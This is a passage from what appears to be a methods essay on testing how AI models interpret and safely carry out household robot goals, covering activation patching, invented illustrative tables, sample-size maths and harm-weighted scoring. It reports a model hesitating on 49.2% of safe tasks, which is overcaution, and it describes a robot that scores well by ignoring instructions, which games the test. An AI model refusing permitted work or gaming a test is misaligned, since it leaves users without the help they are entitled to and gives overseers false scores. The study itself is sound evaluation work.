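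If the model's activations are available, an experimenter can test whether it uses the relevant physical quantity. In the pan example without the chair, they could run the model once with a child who can reach 110 cm and once with a child who can reach 150 cm, then copy the activations for the child's reach from the second run into the first. If the model now chooses the shelf at 190 cm instead of the one at 140 cm, it uses its record of the child's reach to set the goal. As a control, they could copy the activations for something irrelevant, such as the pan's colour, which should change nothing.

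### An invented set of results

The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of pairs in which a text-trained model and a matched image-trained model got both versions right.

| Condition | Text-trained | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Word-matching program (floor) | 30 | 30 |
| Second group of people (ceiling) | 95 | 95 |
| A. Scene in words, choose the end state | 80 | 85 |
| B. Scene in words, formal goal checked against the end states | 68 | 73 |
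| C. Scene in words, formal goal must match one reference exactly | 35 | 38 |
| D. Camera view, choose the end state | – | 70 |
| E. Camera view, robot carries out the instruction | – | 45 |
| F. Robot receives the correct goal and carries it out | – | 64 |

Differences between the rows suggest where the errors come from.

| Difference | Text-trained | Image-trained | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
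| People minus A | 15 | 10 | Interpretation |
| A minus B | 12 | 12 | Conditions the model recognises when shown but leaves out unprompted, or trouble with the notation |
| B minus C | 33 | 35 | Scoring convention |
| A minus D | – | 15 | Sight |
| D minus E | – | 25 | Planning and movement |

The text-trained model recovers 77% of the headroom in row A, since (80 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 0.77, and the image-trained model recovers 85%. If the models are well matched, the five-point difference in their raw scores is what training on images added to interpretation. Most of the image-trained robot's failures have other causes.

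Some of the 15-point loss attributed to sight may come from the photographs rather than the model, because a photograph may not show how high a shelf is. Testing people with only the camera view would check this. If their score also fell, from 95 to 88, the photographs would account for about seven of the 15 points.

Row F provides a check on movement. If sight and interpretation succeed in 70% of pairs and movement in 64%, and the two are independent, the robot should succeed in 0.70 × 0.64 ≈ 45% of pairs, as it does in row E. A score of 20% there would suggest that the planner chose the right goal but the part that moves the arm didn't follow it.

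### How many pairs it takes

A five-point gap can easily arise by chance. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide no evidence about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on d, the share of pairs that exactly one of the models gets right. To detect a gap of g in four out of five experiments at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

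n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. If exactly one model is right on 20% of pairs, this gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 620 pairs. The last column uses the average gap that Yang and colleagues found between matched models.

| Pairs that exactly one model gets right | Pairs needed for a 5-point gap | Pairs needed for a 2.3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
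| 10% | 310 | 1,480 |
| 20% | 620 | 2,960 |
| 33% | 1,030 | 4,890 |

The last row corresponds to an example in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), where scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30 require 1,028 items. Kotawala warns about a common shortcut, multiplying the sample size from a calculator for independent groups by one minus the correlation. With three of the five tools compared, this gives 515 items, about half the correct number.

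The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If many come from the same kitchen, a model that misjudges the height of one shelf may fail all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that such grouping made the true standard error on one reading test three times the simple estimate. If the true standard error here were 1.5 times the simple estimate, the test would need 1.5² × 620 ≈ 1,400 pairs. Using a new scene for every pair avoids the problem.

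Testing 620 pairs in words takes little time, but testing them on a robot takes 1,240 runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 20.5 minutes per task when it controlled an arm directly. At that rate, the runs would take almost 18 days of continuous operation. An experimenter might run only 100 of the pairs on the robot, which is enough to detect a gap of about 12 points.

### Two patterns that would mislead

A robot can succeed without reading the instruction. Suppose 70% of the instructions in a test ask for the upper shelf, and the robot always uses the upper shelf. It gets 70% of single instructions right but never gets both instructions in a pair right. GPT-5.2 showed a milder version of this problem in Lu and colleagues' results. It approved 96.9% of the safe instructions but judged both instructions correctly in only 15.7% of pairs. Rerunning the test with blank instructions, as Fang and colleagues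 did with robots, is another way to detect the problem.

A low score can also come from the scoring convention, as in row C of the invented results. Son and colleagues noticed that models differ in which extra conditions they add to a goal, so they counted only how many of the reference conditions each model found. This avoids penalizing harmless additions, but a model could get full marks by listing every condition it can think of, including contradictory ones. Checking the goal against sorted end states avoids both problems.

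As with the VirtualHome goals, a score that jumps after a little training is another sign that the model's errors came from not knowing the benchmark's conventions. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the safety labels of 2,418 examples, and its score on new pairs rose from 27.7% to 83.5%. The model probably either learned how much risk the benchmark tolerates or picked up patterns in the wording of the unsafe instructions, since the new pairs came from the same process as the training examples. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the model a few examples of the convention from unrelated tasks and then testing it on items written by other people.

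### Weighting errors by harm

Counting misread goals gives the same weight to a robot that puts clean plates in the wrong cupboard and one that leaves a hot pan beside a toddler. The people who sort the end states can also grade the unacceptable ones by how much harm they would do and whether anyone could undo it.

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 provide grades for this. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) had two language models rate household hazards from 1 to 10 and grouped the averages into four degrees of severity. When three people ranked 30 pairs of hazards, their majority agreed with the grades on 28. Lu and colleagues, drawing on an industrial safety standard, multiplied severity by likelihood, each from 1 to 5, and kept only hazards that scored at least 9. This rule keeps a moderate injury that is fairly likely (3 × 3) but drops a very unlikely death (5 × 1),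 which makes it a poor rule for a robot that will work in thousands of homes. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, grades consequences from S1 to S5 and reserves S5 for death, severe injury and comparable irreversible harm, however likely it is.

Cui and colleagues made reversibility part of the task. After a failure, a robot may recover by itself only if it has done no irreversible harm and has a workable remedy. Otherwise it should call a person. They also reported errors of too much and too little caution separately. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a harmful objective, and it simply proceeded on only 4.6% of the tasks that required a refusal, a question or a safeguard. But it did not simply proceed on 49.2% of safe tasks. The models that Lu and colleagues tested mostly erred toward too little caution. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference,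 which matters because needless caution makes a robot less useful but rarely injures anyone.

Farag and colleagues come closest to the written half of the proposed test, because they gave the models an exact description of each room. Qwen3-32B, which is text-only, judged 92.6% of single actions correctly, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (88.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (87.5%), so a lack of images evidently didn't stop it from recognising hazards in words. When the models had to plan whole tasks, such as boiling a potato, Gemini produced a safe and successful plan for up to 78% of them and Qwen for only 31%. In 62% of the tasks that Gemini finished unsafely, it left a hazard behind, such as a stove still switched on. Leaving no such hazards is an unstated condition of the goal, but Gemini's prompt included general safety guidelines, so the model may have lost track of this condition while planning.

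Son and colleagues scored goal interpretation separately from planning. For tasks with a hidden hazard, OpenAI's o1 found 93.8% of the relations in the safe goal state and 70.6% of the object states, but only 44.75% of its plans were safe and successful. Missing steps were the most common fault. So a model can get most of the goal right and still cause harm through its plan. A test that measures only movement can't show whether the model understood the goal. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), for example, checks whether robot models stay still when given a dangerous instruction, but a robot could also stay still because it didn't understand the instruction.

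None of these benchmarks weights its headline score by harm. An experimenter could multiply the number of errors of each grade by a weight, but the result depends heavily on the weights. In this invented example, each model has carried out 1,000 instructions.

| Consequence of the misread goal | Errors, model A | Errors, model B | Gentle weights | Steep weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easily undone | 90 | 150 | 1 | 1 |
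| Costly but repairable | 8 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Severe or irreversible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |

Model A has the better total with the gentle weights (114 against 172) but the worse total with the steep weights (2,170 against 1,240). No experiment can determine how many misplaced plates are as bad as a burned child, so the counts for each grade should appear next to any weighted total. With the steep weights, the result also depends on a difference of one severe error (two against one), which could easily be chance.

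Because severe errors are rare, the test should include more high-risk items than a normal household would produce, and its totals should then be adjusted for how often such instructions come up. Even a model that makes no severe errors on 620 high-risk items could have a true error rate of almost 0.5%, since a model with a 0.5% rate would have about a 4% chance of the same result (0.995⁶²⁰ ≈ 0.04). In a home with one such instruction a day, that rate would mean a severe error about every seven months.
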